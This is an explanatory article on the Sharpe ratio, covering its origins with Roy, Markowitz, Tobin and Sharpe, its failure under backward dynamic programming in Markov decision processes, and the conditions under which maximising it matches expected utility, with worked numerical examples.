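# The Sharpe ratio and its use in sequential decision making

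## Returns, risk and decisions made in stages

The Sharpe ratio measures an investment's reward per unit of risk. It equals the mean excess return divided by the standard deviation of that excess return, where the excess return is what the investment earns beyond a riskless asset such as a Treasury bill. The economist William Sharpe proposed the ratio in 1966. *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, a CFA Institute guide for investment professionals, calls it the industry standard for measuring risk-adjusted performance. In *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) still call it the dominant metric of investment skill, but add that people routinely draw flawed conclusions from it.

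The Sharpe ratio comes from the theory of a single choice, in which an investor picks a portfolio, holds it for one period and collects the result. But many decisions are made in stages. A fund manager rebalances every month and a shop reorders stock every week, and each choice changes the situation in which the next is made. The usual way to solve such problems is to start at the last stage and work backwards. This method is suitable when the goal is to maximize the average result, but it can fail when the goal is to maximize the average divided by the standard deviation.

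### Return, risk and the ratio

The return on an investment over a period is its gain divided by its starting value, so a fund that grows from 100 to 109 in a year has returned 9%. If a Treasury bill paid 3% over the same year, the fund's excess return was 6%. Investors sometimes compare a fund with a benchmark, such as a share index, instead of a riskless asset. In his teaching slides *Mutual Fund Performance Measurement*, Sharpe reserves the term "differential return" for that case, but the arithmetic is the same and "excess return" commonly covers both.

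Before the year begins, nobody knows the return, so a forecaster assigns probabilities to the possible values. Suppose the fund will return either 24% or −6%, with equal chances, while the Treasury bill pays a certain 3%. The excess return is 21% or −9%. Its mean, the average weighted by probability, is 6%. Both outcomes lie 15 percentage points from the mean, so the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.15 squared, or 0.0225. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 15%. The Sharpe ratio is 6 divided by 15, or 0.40.

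Doubling the stake does not change the Sharpe ratio. An investor who borrows at the riskless rate to hold twice as much of the fund faces excess returns of 42% or −18%, with a mean of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%, so the ratio is still 0.40. The stake does affect the main alternative, the mean-variance objective, which is the mean minus a constant times the variance. With a constant of 2, the original position scores 0.06 − 2 × 0.0225 = 0.015 and the doubled position scores 0.12 − 2 × 0.09 = −0.06. The mean-variance objective therefore determines how much of the fund to hold, given the investor's distaste for risk, while the Sharpe ratio only ranks funds.

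The 0.40 above is an ex ante ratio because it comes from a forecast distribution. An ex post ratio comes from past returns. The CFA Institute guide describes Sharpe's original ratio as a forward-looking tool for a single period. But forecasts are hard to obtain, and Sharpe notes that in practice analysts use the mean and standard deviation of past returns, such as those from the last 36 months, to predict the next month.

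The ex post and ex ante ratios can differ widely. Suppose the fund runs for four years and has three good years and one bad one, with excess returns of 21%, 21%, 21% and −9%. The average is 13.5%. The sample standard deviation (with the sum of squared deviations divided by one less than the number of observations) is again 15%. The ex post ratio is therefore 0.90, more than twice the true ex ante ratio. The chance of getting exactly three good years and one bad one is one in four.

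### Decisions in stages

The standard model of a staged decision is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the decision maker observes a state, which describes the current situation, and chooses an action. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the reward at that step and of the next state. The process is called "Markov" because, given the current state and action, these probabilities do not depend on how the process reached that state. For an investor, the state might include current wealth and market conditions, the action would be the split between assets, and the reward would be the period's gain.

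A policy is a rule that fixes which action to take in each situation. In the most general case the rule can depend on the entire history of states, actions and rewards. Followed from the start, a policy produces a random stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the classical theory adds them up with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, which in finance reflects the time value of money. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ma, Liu and Xia, 2025) gives another interpretation, in which the process has a fixed chance of stopping at every step and the discount accounts for rewards that may never arrive. With a fixed number of steps, γ can also equal 1, which gives the undiscounted sum of rewards.

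The classical goal is the policy with the highest expected G. One could list every policy, compute its expected total and take the best, but the list grows explosively. The mathematician Richard Bellman found the way round this. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, observed that a decision maker never needs the whole sequence of future choices, only a prescription for what to do now given the current state. Bellman's principle of optimality holds that whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must themselves be optimal for the state it led to. Write Vₜ(s) for the highest expected discounted reward obtainable from step t onwards, starting in state s. The principle then becomes an equation, the Bellman recursion:

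Vₜ(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′) }

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward of action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. V is zero after the last step, so one can compute its values backward from there.

Suppose a shopkeeper is planning for two seasons with a discount factor of 0.9. In the first season, the shopkeeper can take profits, which earns 3 and leaves a 20% chance of strong demand next season, or reinvest, which earns 1 and leaves an 80% chance of strong demand. Otherwise demand is weak. In the second season, the shopkeeper can stay steady or expand. Under strong demand, staying steady earns 4 for certain, while expanding earns 10 or 0 with equal chances. Under weak demand, staying steady earns 1, while expanding earns 4 or −4 with equal chances.

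Start with the second season. If demand is strong, expanding is worth 5 on average against 4, so the value of that state is 5. If demand is weak, expanding is worth 0 against 1, so the value is 1. Now step back to the first season and use only those two numbers:

- Take profits: 3 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) = 4.62
- Reinvest: 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1) = 4.78

The best policy is to reinvest, then expand if demand is strong and stay steady if it is weak. A shopkeeper who looked only at the first season's earnings would take profits instead. The spread of outcomes doesn't matter when the goal is to maximize the expected total, so under strong demand the shopkeeper chooses an even chance of 10 or 0, which averages 5, over a sure 4.

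This problem has only eight policies that react to current demand, so listing them all would be easy. With ten seasons of the same kind, there would be 524,288 such policies, but the backward method would need to compute only 38 action values.

### What backward solution needs

Dynamic programming works for an expected total because the total is the sum of the expected immediate reward and the expected later rewards, and improving the later part never makes the total worse. Iwamoto (1977) remarks in *The Second Principle of Optimality* that work on dynamic programming had assumed both properties, known as separability (or recursiveness) and monotonicity, sometimes without stating them.

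Because of separability, the shopkeeper can ignore the first season's earnings when choosing in the second. Whether the till already holds 1 or 3, that amount adds equally to the value of staying steady and of expanding, so it cannot change which is better. Monotonicity lets the single number 5 replace everything that might follow strong demand. If some new option raised that 5 to 6, the value of reinvesting would rise by 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72 and that of taking profits by 0.18, so no first-season choice would become worse. In *Elements of sequential decision processes*, Denardo (1966) made monotonicity the defining assumption of the problems that dynamic programming can solve, and proved that under it one policy is best for all states.

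*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) examines which criteria the backward method can optimise exactly when they are applied to the random total reward of an undiscounted problem with a fixed number of steps. It shows that any such criterion must pass two tests on how it ranks gambles. First, adding the same sure amount to two gambles must not reverse their order, which corresponds to separability. Second, if one gamble ranks above another, it must still do so after each is mixed, in the same proportions, with any third gamble. This corresponds to monotonicity, because the mixture represents the chance moves that lead to different next states.

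Among continuous criteria, only the mean, the exponential utility, and criteria that always rank gambles in the same order as one of them meet both conditions. The exponential utility is (1/λ) log E[exp(λG)], where E denotes the expected value and a negative λ expresses aversion to risk. The Sharpe ratio is not one of these criteria, which is why the Bellman recursion fails for it.

### Three ratios for one policy

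An investment held for one period has one excess return and so one Sharpe ratio. But a policy yields a stream of rewards, so a mean can be divided by a standard deviation in three natural ways.

The per-period ratio is the mean of the single-step reward divided by its standard deviation, with each state weighted by how often the process visits it in the long run. Ma and colleagues use this ratio and a discounted version that gives earlier steps more weight.

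The total-return ratio divides the mean of a run's total reward, or of its final gain in wealth, by the standard deviation, both taken across possible runs. It suits a fund manager who rebalances during the year but is judged on the one-year result. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) uses this example.

To find the within-path ratio, one computes the Sharpe ratio of the rewards along each run, as an analyst would from a track record, and then averages over runs. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) maximise this average in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*.

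A small example shows how they differ. An investor picks one of three funds, holds it for two periods and then chooses again, indefinitely. Rewards are excess returns in percentage points, added rather than compounded. Each fund has two equally likely sequences of rewards. All three funds have an average reward of 4 per period, so the differences in the table come entirely from risk.

| Fund | Possible runs | Per-period ratio | Total-return ratio | Within-path ratio |
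|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 1 then 2, or 6 then 7 | 1.57 | 1.60 | **8.00** |
| Rebound | 1 then 6, or 7 then 2 | 1.57 | **8.00** | 1.60 |
| Middle | 2 then 4, or 4 then 6 | **2.83** | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The Rebound fund's single-step rewards are 1, 6, 7 and 2, with mean 4 and standard deviation 2.55, so their Sharpe ratio is 1.57. The total rewards of the two runs are 7 and 9, with mean 8 and standard deviation 1, so their ratio is 8. Within the run 1 then 6, the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation 2.5, so the ratio is 1.4. The ratio within the other run, 7 then 2, is 1.8, and the two ratios average 1.6.

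Each fund is best by one ratio. Trend and Rebound pay the same four rewards equally often, so their per-period ratios are equal. They differ only in how rewards are paired within a run. Rebound pairs a poor period with a good one, so its total hardly varies. Trend pairs poor periods with poor and good with good, so its rewards vary little within a run but its total is either 3 or 13. An investor who maximised the within-path ratio would choose Trend, the fund with the widest spread of totals in the table.

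Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of algorithms that learn policies from sample runs, face the same choice when they define variance. They can measure the variance of the total reward or of the per-step reward. *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning (2020)* contrasts the two approaches, and *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient (2025)* lists work on both. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, argued for the per-step variance because a trading bank monitors its profit and loss daily and cannot wait for the year's total.

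They also built a deterministic example in which two policies always earn the same total, so the variance of the total is zero for both, but one has a hundred times the per-step variance of the other. The variance of the discounted total can never exceed the per-step variance divided by (1 − γ)², so keeping the per-step variance low also limits the risk in the total. A low variance in the total does not limit the per-step variance, since a share price can swing all day and close where it opened.

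The algorithms differ, as the best policies do. For the per-period ratio, Ma and colleagues use Dinkelbach's transform, which replaces the ratio with a series of problems of the form numerator minus a constant times denominator, and they improve the policy from one problem to the next. The ratio for the total is harder to optimise. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that maximising the mean total under a cap on its variance is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and their own exact method has to add the reward accumulated so far to the state. For the within-path ratio, Nägele and colleagues add three running figures to the state: the mean of the rewards so far, the mean of their squares and the number of steps. The reward at each step becomes the change in the run's ratio since the previous step. These changes add up to the final ratio, so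 the result is an ordinary MDP and the usual Bellman recursion applies.

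## The origin of the ratio, 1952 to 1994

In 1952 Harry Markowitz and Andrew Roy independently published ways of choosing a portfolio from the mean and standard deviation of its return. Roy's article contained a ratio very close to the Sharpe ratio. James Tobin added a riskless asset in 1958, which turned the ratio into the slope of a straight line. William Sharpe used that slope to rate mutual funds in 1966 and revised its definition in 1994.

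### Two papers in 1952

An investor who cares only about expected return should put everything into the security with the highest expected return, but few investors do. According to Rubinstein's *A History of the Theory of Investments* (2006), economists of the 1930s such as John Hicks came close to explaining why, but relied too heavily on the law of large numbers. They supposed that nearly all the risks would cancel out in a large enough collection of holdings.

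Markowitz rejected this because the returns on securities tend to rise and fall together. For a portfolio with a share x₁ of its money in one security and x₂ in another, the variance of the return is

σ² = x₁²σ₁² + x₂²σ₂² + 2x₁x₂ρσ₁σ₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two returns and ρ is their correlation, which is 1 when they move in perfect step and 0 when they have no linear relation. Suppose every share on a market has a standard deviation of 20% and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Splitting the money equally between two shares lowers the standard deviation to 17.3%, and splitting it equally among a hundred lowers it to 14.2%. Adding more shares cannot bring it below 14.1%. If the shares were uncorrelated, holding a hundred would lower it to 2%.

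How a security moves with the rest of the portfolio therefore matters more than how risky it is alone. Markowitz showed how to compute the portfolios with the lowest variance for each level of expected return, which he called efficient. (The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had anticipated parts of this in 1940, but not in English.) Markowitz did not say which efficient portfolio to choose, since that depends on how much risk the investor will accept.

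In his 1959 book, Markowitz recommended replacing variance with semivariance, which counts only bad outcomes, because investors have no reason to avoid unusually high returns. Rubinstein notes that the book also shows how to solve a many-period consumption and investment problem by working backwards with dynamic programming. The goal was to maximize the expected utility of consumption, which suits this method, rather than a ratio.

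Roy went a step further than Markowitz and identified a single portfolio to hold. Cruz Rambaud and colleagues (2005) describe the two papers as resting on exactly the same premises, but Roy's investor has a more specific aim, which is to minimize the probability of a return at or below some disaster level, d.

To find that chance exactly, the investor would need the whole probability distribution. Roy assumed that the investor knows only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and used Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can land far from its mean. Outcomes at least k away from the mean contribute at least k² times their probability to the variance, so that probability can't exceed σ²/k². A return of d or less lies at least μ − d below the mean, so as long as μ is above d,

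P(R ≤ d) ≤ σ² / (μ − d)²

The investor can't minimise the left-hand side without knowing more, but can minimise the right-hand side by choosing the portfolio with the highest value of

(μ − d) / σ

This is Roy's safety-first ratio. Replace d with the riskless rate and it becomes the Sharpe ratio.

Chebyshev's bound is loose. It limits the chance of disaster for a portfolio with a Roy ratio of 2 to at most 25%, but if the returns are normally distributed the chance is 2.3%. For normal returns, this looseness doesn't affect which portfolio is safest, because the probability of falling below d depends only on the Roy ratio, and the portfolio with the highest ratio has the lowest probability. For other distributions, the portfolio with the highest ratio may not be the safest. If d is zero, an investment that returns 10% nine times in ten and −5% otherwise has a Roy ratio of 1.9, while one that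 returns 1% nine times in ten and 21% otherwise has a ratio of 0.5, even though the first loses money one time in ten and the second never does.

Roy's ranking also depends on the disaster level d, so two investors with the same forecasts can follow his rule and choose different funds. Suppose fund X has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and fund Y has 8% and 20%. An investor whose disaster level is zero gets ratios of 0.5 for X and 0.4 for Y, and picks X. If the disaster level is 3%, the ratios are 0.2 and 0.25, and the investor picks Y. The two funds tie when d is 2%.

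Roy wrote only this one paper on portfolio selection, and Rubinstein treats its neglect as a case of the "Matthew effect", the tendency of credit to go to those who already have it. Markowitz tried to correct this in *The Early History of Portfolio Theory* (1999), writing that he was often called the father of modern portfolio theory but that Roy "can claim an equal share of this honor".

### Tobin's straight line

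Tobin (1958), in *Liquidity Preference as Behavior Towards Risk*, wanted to explain why anyone would hold cash, which paid nothing, when government bonds paid interest. Keynes's explanation was that investors expect interest rates to return to some normal level. This implies that each investor holds either all cash or all bonds, depending on whether they expect bond prices to fall or rise. Tobin looked for a reason one person would hold both.

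In his model an investor puts a fraction A of the money into bonds that pay interest r, and leaves the rest in cash. The bonds may also gain or lose value, by an amount that averages zero and has standard deviation s. The portfolio's expected return is then A × r and its standard deviation is A × s. Dividing one by the other removes A:

expected return = (r / s) × standard deviation

Every mix of cash and bonds lies on a straight line from the origin on a graph of expected return against risk. If bonds have an expected return of 4% and a standard deviation of 10%, the slope is 0.4, and a portfolio with half its money in bonds has an expected return of 2% and a standard deviation of 5%. Cash earns nothing in this model, so the slope is the Sharpe ratio of the bonds. Investors choose a point on the line according to how much they dislike risk, and those who choose a point between the two ends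 hold both assets.

Tobin then allowed many risky assets instead of one. Like Markowitz, he looked for the combination with the lowest variance at each level of expected return, but he also let investors hold cash. He proved that all these combinations contain the risky assets in the same proportions, so a cautious investor and a bold one should own the same risky mix and differ only in how much cash they keep. Economists call this the separation theorem because the choice of risky mix is separate from the choice of how much risk to bear.

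The proof also gives the slope of the best line, the square root of Σ rᵢrⱼVⁱʲ, where rᵢ is the expected return on asset i and Vⁱʲ is an entry in the inverse of the matrix of variances and covariances. When the assets are uncorrelated, this is the square root of the sum of their squared ratios of expected return to standard deviation. Suppose one asset has an expected return of 4% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another, uncorrelated with it, has 6% and 20%. Their ratios are 0.4 and 0.3. The best mix holds about 73% of its money in the first and 27% in the second, and has a ratio of 0.5.

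Tobin stated the limits of the result. It needs an asset that is truly riskless. Without one, the efficient combinations lie along a curve, a hyperbola, and investors with different tastes will want different risky mixes. He also ruled out borrowing, so his line stops at the point where the cash runs out. In the mid-1960s Sharpe and John Lintner let investors borrow as well as lend at the riskless rate, which extends the line upwards without limit. They also assumed that all investors make the same forecasts. Everyone then wants the same risky mix, so that mix must be the whole market, with every security held in proportion to its total value. The result is the capital market line:

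E(R) = r_f + [(E(R_M) − r_f) / σ_M] × σ

Here r_f is the riskless rate, R_M is the return on the market portfolio and σ_M is its standard deviation. The term in square brackets is the market's Sharpe ratio, which gives the extra expected return an investor gets for each extra unit of risk.

A riskless asset also shows why Roy's d needs to equal the riskless rate. Suppose the riskless asset pays 3%. If d is zero, Roy's investor should hold only the riskless asset, since its return can never fall to zero. If d is 5%, every extra pound borrowed to buy fund Y raises the ratio, so the investor should borrow without limit. The ratio is independent of the amount invested, and so describes the fund alone, only when d is exactly 3%.

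### Sharpe's test of mutual funds

Sharpe's 1966 article in the *Journal of Business*, "Mutual Fund Performance", used the slope of the line to judge fund managers. Comparing funds by average return alone was unfair, because a fund that deliberately held risky shares would look skilled in any period when shares did well. Sharpe wanted a measure that would not count differences in objectives as differences in performance. He called the slope the reward-to-variability ratio. According to a profile by the bank LGT, Sharpe credits the economist Eugene Fama with the name "Sharpe ratio".

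Sharpe compared 34 open-end mutual funds, which issue and buy back their own shares on demand, with the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies. The comparison covered 1954 to 1963. Arditti's *Another Look at Mutual Fund Performance* reports that the funds' average ratio, with returns measured after management expenses, was significantly lower than that of the Dow Jones.

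An index pays no managers, so part of this gap would have appeared even if the funds had picked shares as well as the index. A fee lowers a fund's mean return but does not change its standard deviation. A fund with a mean excess return of 9% and a standard deviation of 15% has a ratio of 0.60, and a fee of one percentage point cuts it to 0.53. In his conclusions, which the annotated bibliography *Fund Performance* reprints, Sharpe found that differences in expense ratios explained the differences among funds "to a major extent". He took this as support for the view that the market prices securities well, and that good managers concentrate on spreading risk and spend little on searching for bargains. He added that the burden of proof may reasonably fall on those who think the search is worth its cost.

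Sharpe also asked whether a fund's past ratio helped predict its future one, and cautiously concluded that it did. The differences among funds did not seem entirely temporary, and past performance explained some of them beyond what expenses did. He wanted more research before anyone relied on this finding.

Caution was right, because ten years is a short time to measure a ratio. If returns are independent from year to year, a ratio estimated from a decade of data has a standard error of roughly 0.3, half the 0.60 in the example above. Two equally good funds can end a decade with quite different ratios by luck, though the difference tends to be smaller if they own many of the same shares. A sample of funds that all have ten-year records also leaves out any fund that closed along the way, and Stephen Brown and colleagues showed in 1992 that this kind of selection can make performance look predictable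 when it is not.

Later studies with better data have mostly attributed less of funds' performance to skill. In *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, Carhart (1997) used a sample free of survivor bias and found that expenses and common factors in share returns almost completely explained why some funds kept doing well. The main pattern they did not explain was that the worst funds kept doing badly. Sharpe's finding about expenses has therefore held up better than his finding about past performance.

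Two alternatives to Sharpe's ratio appeared in the same decade. In 1965, Jack Treynor proposed dividing a fund's excess return by its beta instead of its standard deviation. Beta is how much the fund tends to move when the market moves by 1%. Jensen (1967), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, also used beta, but to predict what a fund of that riskiness ought to earn. The actual return minus the predicted return, in percentage points, is now known as Jensen's alpha. Jensen wanted an absolute measure of a manager's ability to forecast prices, whereas a ratio like Sharpe's only ranks funds. He applied his measure to 115 funds and found that on average they did not forecast well enough to beat buying the market and holding it.

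The three measures can disagree about the same fund. Suppose the riskless rate is 3% and the market has a mean return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%. A fund that holds only a few shares has a mean return of 9%, a standard deviation of 25% and a beta of 1. Its Sharpe ratio is 0.24, below the market's 0.33, but its Treynor measure is 6, above the market's 5, and its Jensen's alpha is plus one percentage point. The measures disagree because much of the fund's variation is unrelated to the market, and only the Sharpe ratio counts that variation. It matters much more to someone whose whole risky wealth is in the fund than to someone who holds the fund as a small part of a large portfolio.

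### The 1994 restatement

By the 1990s people were using the ratio for much more than ranking funds against Treasury bills, and Sharpe published a new account of it, "The Sharpe Ratio", in the autumn of 1994. The new definition starts from the difference between two returns. Let R_F be the return on the fund and R_B the return on the benchmark. Then

D = R_F − R_B

Sharpe ratio = mean of D / standard deviation of D

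In the 1966 version, the denominator was the standard deviation of the fund's own return. If the benchmark is a riskless asset with a constant rate, the two versions agree, because subtracting a constant does not change the standard deviation. If the benchmark's return varies, they can differ a lot. Suppose a fund beats its index by an average of one percentage point a year, and the standard deviation of that lead is two points. Its ratio relative to the index is 0.5, whether the index's own volatility is 5% or 30% a year. Many practitioners call the ratio relative to an index the information ratio.

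An article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston compares the monthly returns of a fund it calls XYZ, which holds shares of small companies, with those of a small-company index fund. XYZ outperformed the index fund by 6.72 percentage points in 1996. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of the manager's choices from the performance of small companies in general. The Sharpe ratio, as defined in 1994, can then be calculated from the mean and standard deviation of the year's twelve monthly differences in return.

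D is also the gain, per pound of the position, on a trade that needs none of the investor's own money. The investor buys the fund with money borrowed at the riskless rate or with the proceeds of selling the benchmark short (borrowing it and selling it). Sharpe called this a zero-investment strategy. It has no starting value, so it has no rate of return in the usual sense. The position can be any size without changing the ratio.

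Sharpe explained in *Morningstar's Performance Measures* (1997) that, for any level of risk an investor wants, a strategy that uses fund X has a higher expected return than one that uses fund Y if and only if X has the higher Sharpe ratio.

Funds X and Y from the discussion of Roy illustrate this. X has a mean return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, Y has a mean return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and the riskless rate is 3%.

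| Holding | Mean return | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in X | 5% | 10% | 0.20 |
| All in Y | 8% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Half in Y, half riskless | 5.5% | 10% | 0.25 |

Although Y is twice as risky as X, an investor who can tolerate a risk of 10% does better with half the money in Y and half in the riskless asset than with all of it in X. The mix has an expected return of 5.5%, half a point more than X, at the same risk. Y is also better at a risk of 20%. To reach that risk with X, the investor must borrow an amount equal to the original stake, which gives an expected return of 2 × 5% − 3% = 7%, against 8% from Y. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation without subtracting the riskless rate would have ranked X first, with 0.5 against 0.4.

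This argument is weakest when it relies on borrowing, because anyone can easily mix Y with a Treasury bill, but borrowing at the Treasury's rate is hard. Suppose X had a mean of 6%, so that its ratio of 0.30 beat Y's 0.25. An investor who wanted 20% risk and could borrow at 3% would borrow to invest in X and earn 9% on average. At a borrowing rate of 5%, the same position would earn 7%, and Y would be the better choice despite its lower ratio.

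### Why it became the standard measure

The first reason for the ratio's success is probably that leverage doesn't change it. A manager can raise a fund's average return, and in a good decade its reputation, by borrowing. Jensen's alpha doesn't remove this problem, because a fund with an alpha of one point that doubles its positions with borrowed money has an alpha of two. Tobin had already found that a tax can also leave the ratio of return to risk unchanged. If the government takes half of all interest and gains and refunds half of all losses, it halves both the expected return and the risk of each bond. The slope of the line stays the same, and Tobin's investor responds by holding twice as many bonds, which restores his original expected return and risk.

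The Sharpe ratio also ranks funds without requiring investors to say how much they dislike risk. Investors differ on this, so they use different values of the constant c in the mean-variance objective. Suppose X and Y have mean excess returns of 0.02 and 0.05 and variances of 0.01 and 0.04. If each comes in only one size, Y scores higher when c is below 1 and X scores higher when c is above 1. If investors can choose how much to hold, a fund's best score is its squared Sharpe ratio divided by 4c. This is 0.0625/(4c) for Y and 0.04/(4c) for X, so Y scores higher for every c. A company that publishes fund rankings for thousands of readers can therefore use one list for all of them, provided each reader will hold just one of the funds beside the riskless asset. Whether those readers should care only about means and standard deviations depends on their utility.

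In his 1997 slides, *Mutual Fund Performance Measures, Factor Models*, Sharpe sorted the common measures by whether they depend on scale. He classified Morningstar's star ratings, which give five stars to the top tenth of each group of similar funds, as utility-based in form but scale-independent in substance. The rating seemed to reflect a particular taste for risk, but in effect it ranked funds regardless of how much of each an investor held.

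The third attraction is statistical. Suppose an analyst has n past excess returns and wants to know whether the true mean could be zero. The usual test divides the sample mean by its standard error, which is the sample standard deviation divided by √n. The result is the t-statistic:

t = mean / (standard deviation / √n) = Sharpe ratio × √n

An analyst can therefore test significance using only the ratio and the length of the record, as long as the returns are independent of one another. A monthly ratio of 0.2 over 36 months gives a t-statistic of 1.2, well below the value of about 2 that researchers usually ask for. At that ratio, reaching 2 would take 100 months. The four-year fund in the first section, with an ex post ratio of 0.90, has a t-statistic of 1.8, but with only four observations it would need about 3.2. The ratio in this formula has to cover the same period as each observation,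 so a monthly ratio goes with a count of months. Converting it to a yearly figure takes further assumptions.

The same formula implies that a track record reveals little about expected return. In Institutional Investor's *Risk Gets Riskier*, Christopher Jones, research chief at the advisory firm Financial Engines, calculated that it would take 1,600 years of annual returns on the S&P 500 to estimate its expected return to within one or two percentage points. With a standard deviation of 20% a year, 1,600 years of returns give a standard error of half a percentage point, so a range of two standard errors either side of the estimate extends one point in each direction.

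The convenience of a single number can also discourage further research. The same article describes the ratio as a crutch for investors who no longer do their own. It also quotes Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, on a risk the ratio does not measure, which is that shares in small companies can be hard to sell quickly. The mean and standard deviation of their past returns may not reflect this.

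## When it is sensible to maximise the ratio, from 1958

An investor who picks the fund with the highest Sharpe ratio makes the best choice if four conditions hold. The investor can borrow and lend any amount at one riskless rate. The investor chooses once, for a single period, and does not trade again before it ends. The investor owns nothing else whose return is correlated with the fund's. The investor can judge a fund by the mean and variance of its return alone, because of either the investor's preferences or the shape of the return distributions.

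Most of the debate since 1958 concerns the last condition. Economists usually describe preferences under risk with a utility function, which assigns a number to each level of final wealth, and assume that the investor maximises the average of that number. An investor is risk-averse if each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, explain that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this rule from a few axioms of rational choice. The axioms do not mention means or variances, so a defence of the Sharpe ratio has to show that it leads to the same choice as maximising expected utility.

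### An exact case

The cleanest case combines exponential utility with normally distributed returns. An investor with wealth w puts a pounds into a fund whose excess return D is normal, with mean m and standard deviation s. The rest of the money earns the riskless rate r_f, and if a is larger than w the investor borrows the difference at the same rate. Final wealth is

W = w(1 + r_f) + aD

Exponential utility is u(W) = −exp(−bW), where b measures risk aversion. When W is normal, the average of exp(−bW) is exp(−b × mean + b² × variance / 2), so

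E[u(W)] = −exp(−b [w(1 + r_f) + am − ba²s²/2])

The expression in square brackets is the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the investor values as highly as the gamble. Without the fund it would be w(1 + r_f), so the fund adds am − ba²s²/2. This is largest when a = m/(bs²), where it equals

m²/(2bs²) = S²/(2b)

with S = m/s, the Sharpe ratio. The fund's mean and standard deviation matter only through S. All investors of this kind therefore rank funds with positive ratios by S, and b affects only how much they invest.

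The fund from the first section has a mean excess return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, which gives a ratio of 0.40. If b is 0.0001 per pound, the best stake is £26,667 and the fund is worth £800 to the investor. A second fund with a mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 8% has a ratio of 0.50. Its best stake is £62,500 and it is worth £1,250, despite its lower average return.

*Portfolio Construction with Gaussian Mixture Returns and Exponential Utility via Convex Optimization* (2022) also shows that, with normal returns and exponential utility, maximising expected utility is equivalent to maximising the mean-variance objective with constant b/2.

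### Borrowing limits and other holdings

The result holds only if the investor can choose any stake. Suppose the investor has only £20,000 and cannot borrow. Putting all of it into the first fund is worth £750, and putting all of it into the second is worth £672. The first fund is the better choice despite its lower ratio, because the investor cannot afford the stake that would make the second fund worth more than the first.

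Other holdings can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the investor already owns an index fund with a ratio of 0.40 and may add one of two others. Fund A has a ratio of 0.35 and a correlation of 0.9 with the index. Fund B has a ratio of 0.20 and no correlation with it. If S_P is the ratio of the existing portfolio, S_F that of the new fund and ρ their correlation, the best mix of the two has a squared ratio of

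S_P² + (S_F − ρS_P)² / (1 − ρ²)

Adding B raises the investor's ratio from 0.40 to 0.447. Adding A raises it to only 0.401, and the investor has to sell A short to do that. Buying a little of a new fund helps only if S_F is greater than ρS_P, which is 0.36 for fund A. *Incremental Sharpe and other performance ratios* (2018) works out how small changes in portfolio weights affect the Sharpe ratio and other ratios that do not depend on scale.

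Johnstone and Lindley note that in the capital asset pricing model, which grew out of the capital market line, an asset with a negative expected return can still have a high price if it tends to rise when the market falls. Few investors strictly meet the condition for maximising the ratio, that the portfolio is their only risky holding, since a salary or a house is also risky.

### Quadratic utility

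Tobin argued in 1958 that considering only the mean and standard deviation of returns is justified if the investor has quadratic utility or if the returns come from a two-parameter family of distributions.

Quadratic utility is u(W) = 2kW − W², and its average is 2kμ − μ² − σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of wealth. The distribution can have any shape. Let g be the gap between k and the wealth the investor would have without the fund. With the best stake, expected utility is

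k² − g² / (1 + S²)

so the fund with the highest ratio is again the best.

Quadratic utility peaks when wealth reaches k, and beyond that point extra money makes the investor worse off. With the best stake, wealth passes the peak whenever the fund's return is more than 1/S standard deviations above its mean. For a fund with a ratio of 0.40 and normal returns, the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations, and returns exceed it 0.6% of the time. For a fund with a ratio of 1, they exceed the threshold 16% of the time. This defect therefore matters little for an ordinary share fund over a year and a great deal for a fund with a high ratio.

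Quadratic utility also implies that people put less money into risky assets as they grow richer, since the best stake is proportional to g. Sinn (1990), in *Expected Utility, μ-σ Preferences, and Linear Distribution Classes*, remarks that he knows of no proposed utility function whose risk aversion rises faster with wealth.

### Returns with the same shape

Sinn in 1983 and Jack Meyer in 1987 showed that neither quadratic utility nor normal returns are necessary if the distributions being compared are shifted and stretched copies of one another, which is called the location-scale condition. Each fund's excess return is then m + sX, where X has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and the same distribution for every fund.

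If the stakes in two funds are set so that each position has a standard deviation of v pounds, the gains are distributed as v(S₁ + X) and v(S₂ + X), where S₁ and S₂ are the funds' Sharpe ratios and X has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If S₂ is higher, the second position has the same distribution as the first plus a sure v(S₂ − S₁) pounds. Anyone who prefers more money to less will therefore choose the second position, whether or not they are risk-averse.

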